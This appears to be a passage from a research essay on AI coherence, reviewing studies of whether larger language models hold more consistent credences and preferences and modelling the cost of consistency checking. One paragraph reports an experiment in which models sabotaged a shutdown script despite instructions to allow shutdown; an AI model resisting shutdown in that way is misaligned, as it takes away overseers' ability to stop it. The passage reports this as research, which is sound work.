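An agent can move further from full coherence while getting better at what it does. A commenter in the "Hot Mess" discussion suggests separating absolute coherence, the ability to bring many parts together for a purpose, from relative coherence, how well the parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. He thinks Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. Similarly, someone who skims a mathematics textbook may be able to solve more problems than before, but understand the new theorems less well than the rest of what they know. Another commenter points out that this is milder than a conflict, because the new theorems don't damage the old knowledge and the reader has only missed some useful connections.

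Sohl-Dickstein has suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. An agent that has 100 units of ability and applies 80% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 80. If its ability grows to 1,000 units and the share falls to 50%, its effectiveness rises to 500, but the ability it wastes also rises, from 20 units to 500. Recovering one percentage point of coherence now gains the agent ten units instead of one, so growth also gives it more reason to repair itself. The share need not fall at all, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites newer work in which larger models have more consistent preferences.

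The number of inconsistencies in an AI's beliefs is a poor guide to the harm they do. An AI that learns a million facts about medieval pottery may add thousands of contradictions and lose nothing, because it never acts on them. An AI that learns to run fifty ports may add only a few dozen, but any of them could send a ship to the wrong place. Full coherence becomes harder to reach in both cases, but incoherence becomes more harmful only in the second.

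An agent may therefore do best to leave much of its incoherence in place and limit the damage. A commenter in the same discussion argues that a capable enough agent can tolerate its incoherence, and could even defeat a less capable but more coherent rival. He adds that an agent with open-ended goals has more reason to become coherent early. A repair that takes ten days and saves one day a week isn't worth making for a month-long task, but it saves far more time than it takes if the agent expects to pursue the same goal for decades.

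## Have larger models turned out to be more consistent?

An AI's beliefs may become harder to reconcile as it learns more, but better training may also make them more consistent. Researchers have tested whether language models' credences obey the probability axioms, whether their choices fit a single ranking, and how much their answers vary when they repeat a task. Larger and more capable models have often had more consistent credences and preferences, with some important exceptions. The results on variation between attempts are mixed.

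### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka and colleagues devised the arbitrage metric and used it in 2024 to test language models on questions about future events. They took the questions from forecasting websites and news articles, using only events that happened after the models' training data ended. Another language model combined the questions into logically related groups, such as "Will there be a strike?" and "Will there be no strike?" The forecasting model then answered each question separately.

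The table lists the ten rules and how often two OpenAI models broke them on the news questions. P, Q and R stand for statements. A model breaks a rule if an exploiter can make a sure profit of at least $0.01.

| Rule | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | 43% | 52% |
| P has the same probability in different words | 27% | 53% |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 10% | 18% |
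| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 20% | 23% |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 13% | 48% |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 38% | 57% |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 75% | 63% |
| "P and Q" equals P times "Q given P" | 88% | 66% |
| The same rule for three statements, P, Q and R | 85% | 54% |
| P equals its average probability after learning whether Q is true | 27% | 45% |

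OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, and Paleka and colleagues considered it one of the best reasoning models of its time. It still broke seven of the ten rules more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Random error can't explain how often it broke them. The negation check tests whether the probabilities given to a statement and its negation add up to 1, allowing for some random error. A forecaster who ran 400 simulations of a perfect model of the world for each question would fail this check about 1% of the time, while o1-mini failed it 56% of the time.

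The three rules that o1-mini broke less often include both rules for multiplying conditional probabilities, which turned out to be the most informative about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. Across the forecasters they tested, breaking the two-statement multiplication rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on forecasting-website questions and −0.36 on news questions, so on news questions the better forecasters were, if anything, less consistent about negation.

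Across all ten rules, the correlation between a model's inconsistency and its Brier score was 0.62 on website questions and 0.49 on news questions. Part of this is because better models do better on tests in general. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the consistency checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the knowledge test did.

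### Spending more compute on each answer

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model more consistent by using more compute at answer time. Their method, ArbitrageForecaster, has three steps:

1. Write one or more questions that are logically related to the original, such as its negation.
2. Ask the model for the probability of each, separately.
3. Work out the consistent prices to which an exploiter would move these probabilities, and answer with the price for the original question.

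One round of corrections leaves some inconsistency, as with the chain of paraphrases described earlier, so the method can run again on its own answers. At depth 2, it corrects probabilities it has already corrected once. Paleka and colleagues proved that if repeated corrections settle on values strictly between 0 and 1, the inconsistency they target shrinks to zero. However, the proof assumes that the method always compares a question with the same related questions. That is realistic for negations and paraphrases, but the other rules require the method to choose a new statement Q, and someone testing the model may choose a different one.

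Using all ten rules takes 49 model calls at depth 1 and 49ʳ calls at depth r. Even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 2 cents per question at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4. At the same rate, depth 2 would cost about $1 and depth 3 about $50. If compute became a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would pay for fewer than two extra levels of depth.

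They therefore tested only one or two rules at a time. Correcting for negation alone takes 16 forecasts per question at depth 4, plus the calls that write the negated questions. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on the news questions changed at depth 4. For the last row, the method instead corrected the forecast four times in sequence, using a new related question each time.

| Rule used for correction | Failures of that rule | Average sure profit, all ten rules | Brier score |
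|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6%, 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Average after learning Q | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The method always made the model more consistent on the rule used for the correction. But correcting for negation raised the total inconsistency by half and made the forecasts less accurate. The model broke the rule for "P and Q" 65% of the time, up from 20%. Its average violation of the two-statement multiplication rule, the measure that tracks accuracy best, more than doubled.

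The shipping firm could run into the same problem. Suppose it has a credence of 0.4 in a strike and 0.4 in no strike. It also has a credence of 0.3 in a strike with late cargo, but only 0.2 in the negation, because the negated question is confusing. The method moves the first pair to 0.5 each and raises the credence in a strike with late cargo to 0.57. The firm now thinks a strike with late cargo is more probable than a strike, a mistake it didn't make before. The correction treats both answers in a pair as equally reliable, so a bad answer to a confusing question distorts the answer to a simple one.

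The last row is more encouraging, since both total inconsistency and the Brier score improved. But Paleka and colleagues didn't see reliable improvements in accuracy, or in consistency on rules that the method didn't use. These experiments used one small model from 2024, so a stronger model might gain more from the same corrections.

### Credences in models from 2026

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on a rule like the last one in the list of ten. Suppose a news source reports that a port will close. A model reads the source's past record and gives a 0.7 probability that the source is careful. It gives a 0.9 probability that the report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 if the source is careless. These probabilities imply a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 probability that the report is true. If the model gives 0.70 when someone asks directly how likely the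 report is to be true, its credences are incoherent.

Potash measured the gap between the direct and the implied answer in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In this example, the log-odds are 0.85 and 1.27, so the gap is 0.42. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, which let him separate a persistent gap from gaps that change with the wording.

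| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can be bigger than the average gap if a model is badly wrong on a few questions, as DeepSeek's was.)

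GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Opus's average gap was a third as large as that of Haiku, the small, fast model in the same family. This suggests that more capable models are more coherent, but the persistent gaps are uncertain because they come from only 83 cases, and Opus's could be as high as 0.14.

More reasoning didn't make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, which are the pieces of text a model writes while working out its answer. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, a model's longer attempts were no more coherent than its shorter ones.

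GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of it, while most of Gemini's would remain. Similarly, averaging would reduce sampling errors much more than the errors that Li and colleagues found in Jev.

The gaps depended heavily on how difficult the question was. When the records gave every probability and the models only had to calculate, all seven had average gaps of 0.055 or less. The gaps were largest when a claim depended on several linked facts and the records gave the evidence only in words such as "usually". On these questions, the gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. An AI that passes simple coherence tests may therefore still be incoherent on the complicated questions that people most want it to answer.

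In every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right, but it lets someone use the gap to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth. Knowing which answer to change is harder, because the more accurate one differed between models. When Gemini's answers disagreed badly, the implied answer was usually closer to the truth. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was more accurate on average.

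*OptimismBench* (2026) found similarly mixed results. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "P and Q" more probable than P in 50 English test items, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of them and Mistral Large in 10%. Another test checked whether a model's probabilities keep moving in the same direction as a cause gets stronger. All five models got the direction wrong in 28% to 33% of cases, and Opus did no better than Haiku. This is a weaker kind of inconsistency, because the probability axioms don't require a stronger cause to have a larger effect. But the conjunction rule appears in many textbooks, and models may have learned it without becoming more consistent in general.

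No model comes close to perfect coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' conditional beliefs satisfied four inequalities at once, with almost no tolerance for error. No model's beliefs met all four in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers can test whether a model's preferences are coherent by offering it many pairs of options and checking whether a single utility function explains its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that the preferences of current language models were surprisingly coherent, and that this coherence emerged as models got larger. They concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

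They fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each option varies randomly from one choice to the next around a fixed average. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows their method, gives the formula for the probability that a model chooses x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√2))

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ is the size of the random variation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

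Suppose the taxi passenger has average utilities of 0 for Berkeley, 1 for San Francisco and 2 for San Jose, and σ is 1. It will choose San Francisco over Berkeley 76% of the time, San Jose over San Francisco 76%, and San Jose over Berkeley 92%. If it always chose San Francisco over Berkeley, San Jose over San Francisco, and Berkeley over San Jose, the formula would fit best if all three cities had the same average, which predicts a 50% chance for every choice. So the better the formula predicts a model's choices, the closer those choices are to a single ranking.

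This test doesn't need to cover every pair. *Pre-training interventions* uses 12,500 comparisons to rank 500 items, which form 124,750 possible pairs. But the test can only detect incoherence that shows up in the comparisons it makes.

Newer tests partly support the claim that larger models are more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and measured how often their pairwise choices among three options formed a circle. On items from Quora, more capable models had fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some weaker models tended to choose options by their position in the question. A model that always picks the first option will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", which makes a circle even if it has no preference among them.

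Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora items weakened slightly to −0.60. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. *AI Revealed Preferences* counts the biased models anyway, because a circle of preferences is incoherent whatever causes it. Including them is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, since an exploiter who knows about the bias can put his preferred option first. It is less reasonable for judging whether larger models have more orderly values.

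Utilities also predict the choices of models from 2026 well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to some of the choices that seven models made about religions, animals, countries and policies, then used them to predict the rest. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the seven judging by the model names, reached 93.6%, and the best model reached 95.6%, so size seems to have made little difference here.

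### Do the choices show real preferences?

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes several criticisms of this research. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving people from different countries. A model without a preference still had to name a country, so something trivial may have decided its answer. When Khan and co-authors added a neutral option to such questions, GPT-4o chose it every time. A utility function fitted to the forced choices could therefore describe associations between words rather than anything the model would give up other things to get.

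Ajayi and co-authors found that fitted preferences break down when researchers make controlled changes to the options. A model that chooses one option over another should still choose it when it is made more attractive, but even the most capable models often switched. This kind of mistake can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a wedding album to a Fabergé egg, but prefers the egg to the album with an extra dollar. If it has the album and a dollar, it will swap both for the egg, then swap the egg for the album alone, losing a dollar even though its preference between the egg and the album seemed clear.

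Other researchers question whether the preferences carry over to what a model does. Trhlik and co-authors found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task, and Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences don't predict its behaviour on real tasks.

These criticisms limit what we can conclude from the finding that larger models give answers that fit a utility function better, but they don't contradict it. An AI that ranks countries consistently in a questionnaire may still waste money by undoing its own work when it runs a business.

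### How much do answers vary between attempts?

Hägele and colleagues studied a different question, which is what share of a model's error comes from variation between attempts. They divide error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

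Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass ten tests, and we score each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The first model fails the same two tests on every attempt. Its error is 0.2, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model has an 80% chance of passing each test on any attempt. Its error is also 0.2, but its average score on each test is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Its error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

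Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- repairing real software in a benchmark called SWE-bench, where automatic tests check each repair
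- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that models' errors came more from variance on questions they reasoned about for longer. This held for every model and kind of task. It also held within single questions, where a model's longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. Models reason longer about harder questions, but differences in difficulty can't explain a pattern among attempts at the same question.

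On easy MMLU questions, larger versions of Qwen3 had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size at every level of difficulty, but on hard questions the bias fell faster than the variance. Two other families of open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence didn't rise with size on hard MMLU questions. The number of tokens the model used to reason about a question predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

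In the experiment with small networks, the largest had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, which allows them to reason for longer, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the rise in error-incoherence on a model's unusually long attempts. These results are compatible because a model may reason for unusually long when it has become confused, whereas a larger budget gives it more opportunity to notice and correct a mistake.

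Averaging several answers worked better. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. If bias contributes 0.04 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.16, averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to 0.005 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to about 0.11.

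Averaging a model's answers over repeated attempts is one of the few ways that extra compute improves consistency at a predictable rate. It works only if the model can try again, so it can't help an AI that has already sent a cargo shipment. It also doesn't help with mistakes that the model makes every time.

### What can a rising ratio tell us?

Critics of the research pointed out that error-incoherence can rise while a model gets better. Suppose a model passes a software test on 20% of attempts and its successor passes on 80%. The variance is 0.16 for both, but the squared bias falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the sum of the two, therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the successor fails a quarter as often. For one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate unless the model never fails.

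This could explain some of the results on size. On hard questions, a larger model may go from never being right to sometimes being right, which raises the ratio. On easy questions, the ratio may fall because the few remaining errors are ones that every attempt makes, such as those where the answer key is wrong. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the answer keys contained no mistakes.

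The same arithmetic can't easily explain the result on length, though. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer. If only the pass rate on each test changed, lower accuracy would make the ratio fall, but the ratio rose.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from the experiments and found that larger models are more consistent, not less, by most conventional measures. They also say the ratio gives counterintuitive results in some cases. Another objection is that varying one's behaviour can be the right strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's choices would vary from game to game.

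The research team accepted some of this. One member said that the name "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, because the measure only covers whether a model's errors are consistent across attempts, and that other kinds of coherence also matter for AI safety. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call it "error incoherence", describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and say they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they happen. They still think the effect of length is robust, and that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

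Whether coherence becomes affordable depends more on the total variance than on the ratio. A shipping firm loses less if its AI makes one random mistake a year than if it makes 50, however consistent those 50 are.

Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, which inspired these experiments, had only 15 participants. Four drew up the list of 60 entries, five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. None of them saw his hypothesis. Within each category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

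This design prevents anyone from adjusting their answers to fit the theory, but the survey still measures impressions. An animal with a few simple aims is easy to describe with a single goal, while a clever person with many interests isn't, even if they manage them well. The survey may therefore show that intelligent things have complicated goals rather than that they pursue them inefficiently.

### Ambiguous questions and retrained models

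A model can also vary its answers for reasons other than incoherence. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This behaviour, which looked like a desire to survive, largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. The models had apparently interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently on different attempts. A model that doesn't care which option it picks will also vary, and it loses nothing by doing so.

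To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions on which the stakes were high or the right answer was obvious. They put each question to a model 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers into groups, so that answers in different groups contradicted each other. The model holds one position if all 20 answers agree and two if they split evenly between two groups. Uneven splits fall in between, so 19 answers against one count as about 1.2 positions.

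Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones such as Claude Fable, held an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim this proves the models are coherent, because they designed the test to detect only obvious contradictions. We would also expect a capable model to be consistent on clear questions with obvious answers, as the results on question difficulty suggest.

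Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had retrained on narrow material were much more incoherent on the same test. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to say "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

Some of these models also got worse at school mathematics, so part of the effect may be a general loss of ability. Adding ordinary material to the training data restored consistency in the two models where Graham and colleagues tried it, although they ran only a few trials. All these models are the same size, so their differences come from training alone.

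## How does the cost ratio move when compute, knowledge and stakes all grow?

The taxi passenger's circular preferences had a cost ratio of 6.7, which fell to 3.3 when the price of compute halved and everything else stayed the same. In practice, an AI also acquires more beliefs and makes decisions with higher stakes. Whether coherence becomes affordable depends on which of the three changes fastest.

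### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its starting numbers are assumptions. Suppose an agent has n beliefs that matter to its decisions, and checking them takes nᵏ steps. If it checks every pair, k is about 2. If it checks every group of three, k is about 3. Each year, three things happen:

- The number of beliefs grows by a factor h.
- The price of a step falls by a factor g.
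- The loss from leaving the beliefs inconsistent grows by a factor s.

The bill for checking is then multiplied by hᵏ/g and the loss by s, so the cost ratio is multiplied each year by:

hᵏ / (g × s)

Suppose that each year the number of beliefs doubles, compute becomes five times cheaper and the loss doubles, so h = 2, g = 5 and s = 2. The ratio is multiplied by 0.8 each year if k is 3, and by 1.6 if k is 4. The table shows the results over five years if checking for inconsistency and tolerating it each cost $100 at the start.

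| k | Bill for checking after five years | Loss from not checking | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $33 | $3,200 | 0.01 |
| 3 | $1,049 | $3,200 | 0.33 |
| 4 | $33,554 | $3,200 | 10.5 |

When k is 3, the bill grows tenfold, but checking becomes a better deal because the loss grows even faster.

The ratio stays constant when hᵏ = g × s, which gives a threshold of k = ln(g × s) / ln h. With these numbers, the threshold is ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3. The agent can keep up with checks on groups of three but falls further behind on groups of four. Even below the threshold, progress may be slow, since a ratio of 6.7 that falls by a fifth each year takes nine years to drop below 1.

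When an agent's number of beliefs doubles, about seven eighths of its groups of three beliefs include at least one new belief, so saving the results of every earlier check avoids only about an eighth of the work.

Knowing which beliefs are related helps much more. If each belief is related to only about 20 others, the number of links grows in proportion to n, so k is 1. The ratio then falls to a fifth of its previous value every year.

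Exact inference behaves differently because the number of steps it takes doubles with each extra unit of treewidth. If the number of variables stays the same, the ratio falls only if treewidth grows by less than about 3.3 units a year. If the number of variables doubles each year, the limit is about 2.3. If the delivery AI's city grows from a grid of 20 by 20 districts to one of 28 by 28, the number of districts nearly doubles, the treewidth rises by eight, and exact inference takes about 500 times as many steps. Even with compute five times cheaper and stakes twice as high, the ratio is about 50 times what it was.

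### How fast does checking get cheaper?

The right value of g depends on what does the checking. If the agent uses a program such as a satisfiability solver, checking gets cheaper as chips improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. This figure, which has a range of 36% to 66%, is based on chips' peak performance and the prices buyers paid. Better solvers would make checking cheaper still.

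If the agent checks its beliefs by asking a language model questions, g is the rate at which a given quality of answer gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated this from archived prices between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the GPQA science questions (range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics (range 5.3 to 25.9). The data on software repair were too thin to show whether the price fell at all.

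The rate also depended on how good the answers had to be. On the science questions, the price fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the most capable group of models, but by a factor of only 1.7 for the least capable. If an agent needs only simple checks, their price may therefore fall slowly.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year overall. It responds to Toby Ord's argument that AI systems increasingly rely on long reasoning, which, unlike training, must be paid for again at every use. In one example, reaching about 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about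 five in a year. But small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than on real work, so the price of reliable checking may be falling more slowly.

Other estimates differ because they measure the price of a token instead of the price of a finished task. Epoch AI earlier found that the token price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it now considers this poor evidence, partly because it leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, or fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year.

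The next table shows the threshold value of k for several of these rates, assuming stakes double each year. The ratio falls if k is below the threshold.

| Source of the falling price | g | Threshold if beliefs grow 1.5 times a year | If they double | If they triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Economy token prices (Du) | 1.88 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Fixed benchmark score, low estimate | 5 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
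| Fixed benchmark score, high estimate | 10 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

If beliefs double each year and only chips improve, the agent can't even keep up with checking pairs.

### When the checker has to be as good as the agent

The figures of 5 to 10 assume that a checker of fixed ability is good enough. If the agent's beliefs become so sophisticated that only the newest models can find the mistakes, the price of a check may rise instead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more of it, the best score costs ten times as much.

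With a threefold rise, g is one third, and the ratio rises even if the agent gains no beliefs, unless its stakes at least triple. Stakes may well grow if the models are doing more valuable work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes AI systems using more compute because they take on larger tasks from their using more on a given task. The benchmarks in Gundlach and colleagues' study contain the same questions every year, so the rise they measured is in spending on a given task, which doesn't by itself imply higher stakes.

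An agent could save a lot by giving simple checks to a cheaper model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, reports that the same task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, about 154 times less. If compute became five times cheaper every year, GPT-6 Astra would take about three years to reach GLM's current cost. At k = 3, a checker that costs 154 times less can cover about 5.4 times as many beliefs for the same money. But a cheaper checker may itself be inconsistent. In Potash's tests, the gap between direct and implied answers was about three times as large for GLM 5.3 as for GPT-6.1 Sol.

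The ratio also falls when each round of checking covers more money. *Diagon* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents trade contracts for work. Each decision about a contract uses about the same number of tokens, whatever the contract is worth, and a contract for one task doesn't earn enough to cover the deliberation needed to trade it. The designers therefore put ten tasks in each contract. If deciding costs 3 cents and each task earns 1 cent, an agent loses 2 cents on a one-task contract and makes 7 cents on a ten-task contract.

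### When compute gets dearer

The price of computing power doesn't always fall. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that the cloud company Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21% on selected chips from October, its second rise in three months.

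Better software can offset higher rents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If that continued while rents rose by 35%, g would be about 2.2. If beliefs and stakes both doubled, the threshold for k would then be about 2.2 instead of 3.3.

Checking would add to the demand for compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If beliefs double each year and k is 3, the number of checks grows eightfold each year. If AI companies start by using 1% of this capacity for checking, that share would have to grow by a factor of 1.74 each year and would reach 100% in just over eight years. Long before then, competition for chips would raise the price of compute, so g could not stay at 5. The model's favourable result at k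 = 3 holds only while checking remains a small part of what AI systems do.

Epoch AI expects that a compute shortage would raise the price of the most capable models, while smaller, cheaper models would quickly catch up with today's best. An agent that can use a small model as its checker would be partly protected from the higher prices.

### How much checking is worth buying?

So far, the agent could only remove an inconsistency or leave it alone. Often it can instead reduce the inconsistency gradually, for example by running more simulations. Suppose each check costs p dollars and x checks leave an expected loss of A/x dollars, where A is fixed. The loss shrinks this way when the errors come from random sampling and the exploiter's profit is proportional to the square of the gap. Four times as many samples halve the gap, which cuts the profit to a quarter.

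The agent wants to minimize the total of what it spends on checks and what it still loses:

total = px + A/x

We can find the best x without calculus:

1. For any x, the total equals (√(px) − √(A/x))² + 2√(Ap).
2. The second term doesn't depend on x, and the first is a square, so it can't be negative. The total is lowest when the square is zero.
3. The square is zero when px = A/x, so the agent should spend exactly as much on checks as it still loses.
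4. This happens when x = √(A/p), and the spending and the remaining loss are then both √(Ap).

Suppose A is 1,000,000 and a check costs 1 cent. The agent should run 10,000 checks, which cost $100 and leave an expected loss of $100. If it ran 40,000 checks, it would spend $400 to reduce the loss to $25. If the price falls to a quarter of a cent, it should run 20,000 checks, and its spending and expected loss both fall to $50. At a hundredth of the original price, both are $10. Both amounts fall in proportion to the square root of the price, so no price above zero makes full coherence the best choice.

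The formula can't hold for very small x, because the loss with no checks is finite. If the agent could lose at most $150 by never checking, it should not pay 1 cent a check, since the lowest total cost at that price is $200. Checking becomes worthwhile once the price falls below about 0.56 cents a check.

The loss may also shrink more slowly. If the exploiter can trade a fixed number of tickets at fixed prices, his profit is proportional to the gap itself, so quadrupling the samples only halves his profit. The agent should then spend half as much on checks as it still loses to the exploiter. Both amounts shrink with the cube root of the price of compute, so compute has to become eight times cheaper to halve them.

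Suppose the agent in this version of the model has to run checks in proportion to nᵏ to keep the same share of its stakes safe, so that A grows by a factor of s × hᵏ each year. With the earlier numbers and k = 3, the remaining loss grows by a factor of √(2 × 8 / 5), or about 1.8 a year. The stakes double, so the loss as a share of them falls by about 11%. At k = 4, the loss grows 2.5 times a year and its share of the stakes rises by 26%. The share falls only if k is below the same threshold as before, 3.3, while the loss in dollars falls only if k is below about 1.3. Between those two values, an AI could lose a smaller fraction of what it handles to incoherence each year but more money.

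### The numbers nobody has measured

Researchers have estimated g, but nobody has measured h, the growth in the number of beliefs that matter to an AI's decisions. We can make a rough guess at h from training compute. Epoch AI says this has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, and Gundlach and colleagues use the rule that a model's parameter count grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. If the number of beliefs is proportional to the parameter count, h is √5, or about 2.24. With g = 5 and s = 2, this lowers the threshold for k from 3.3 to 2.9. At k = 3, the ratio rises by 12% a year instead of falling by 20%, so a small error in h can reverse the conclusion.

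Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and will reach a practical limit of about nine months by around 2027. If developers don't compensate by using more chips, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Under the same guess, h would be 1.9 and the threshold 3.6, and the ratio at k = 3 would fall again.

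Nobody has measured the exponent k for a real AI's beliefs either, and the hardness theorems and solver tests don't give it. The exponent may also differ between subjects, since facts about cafés have fewer connections than facts about a power grid.

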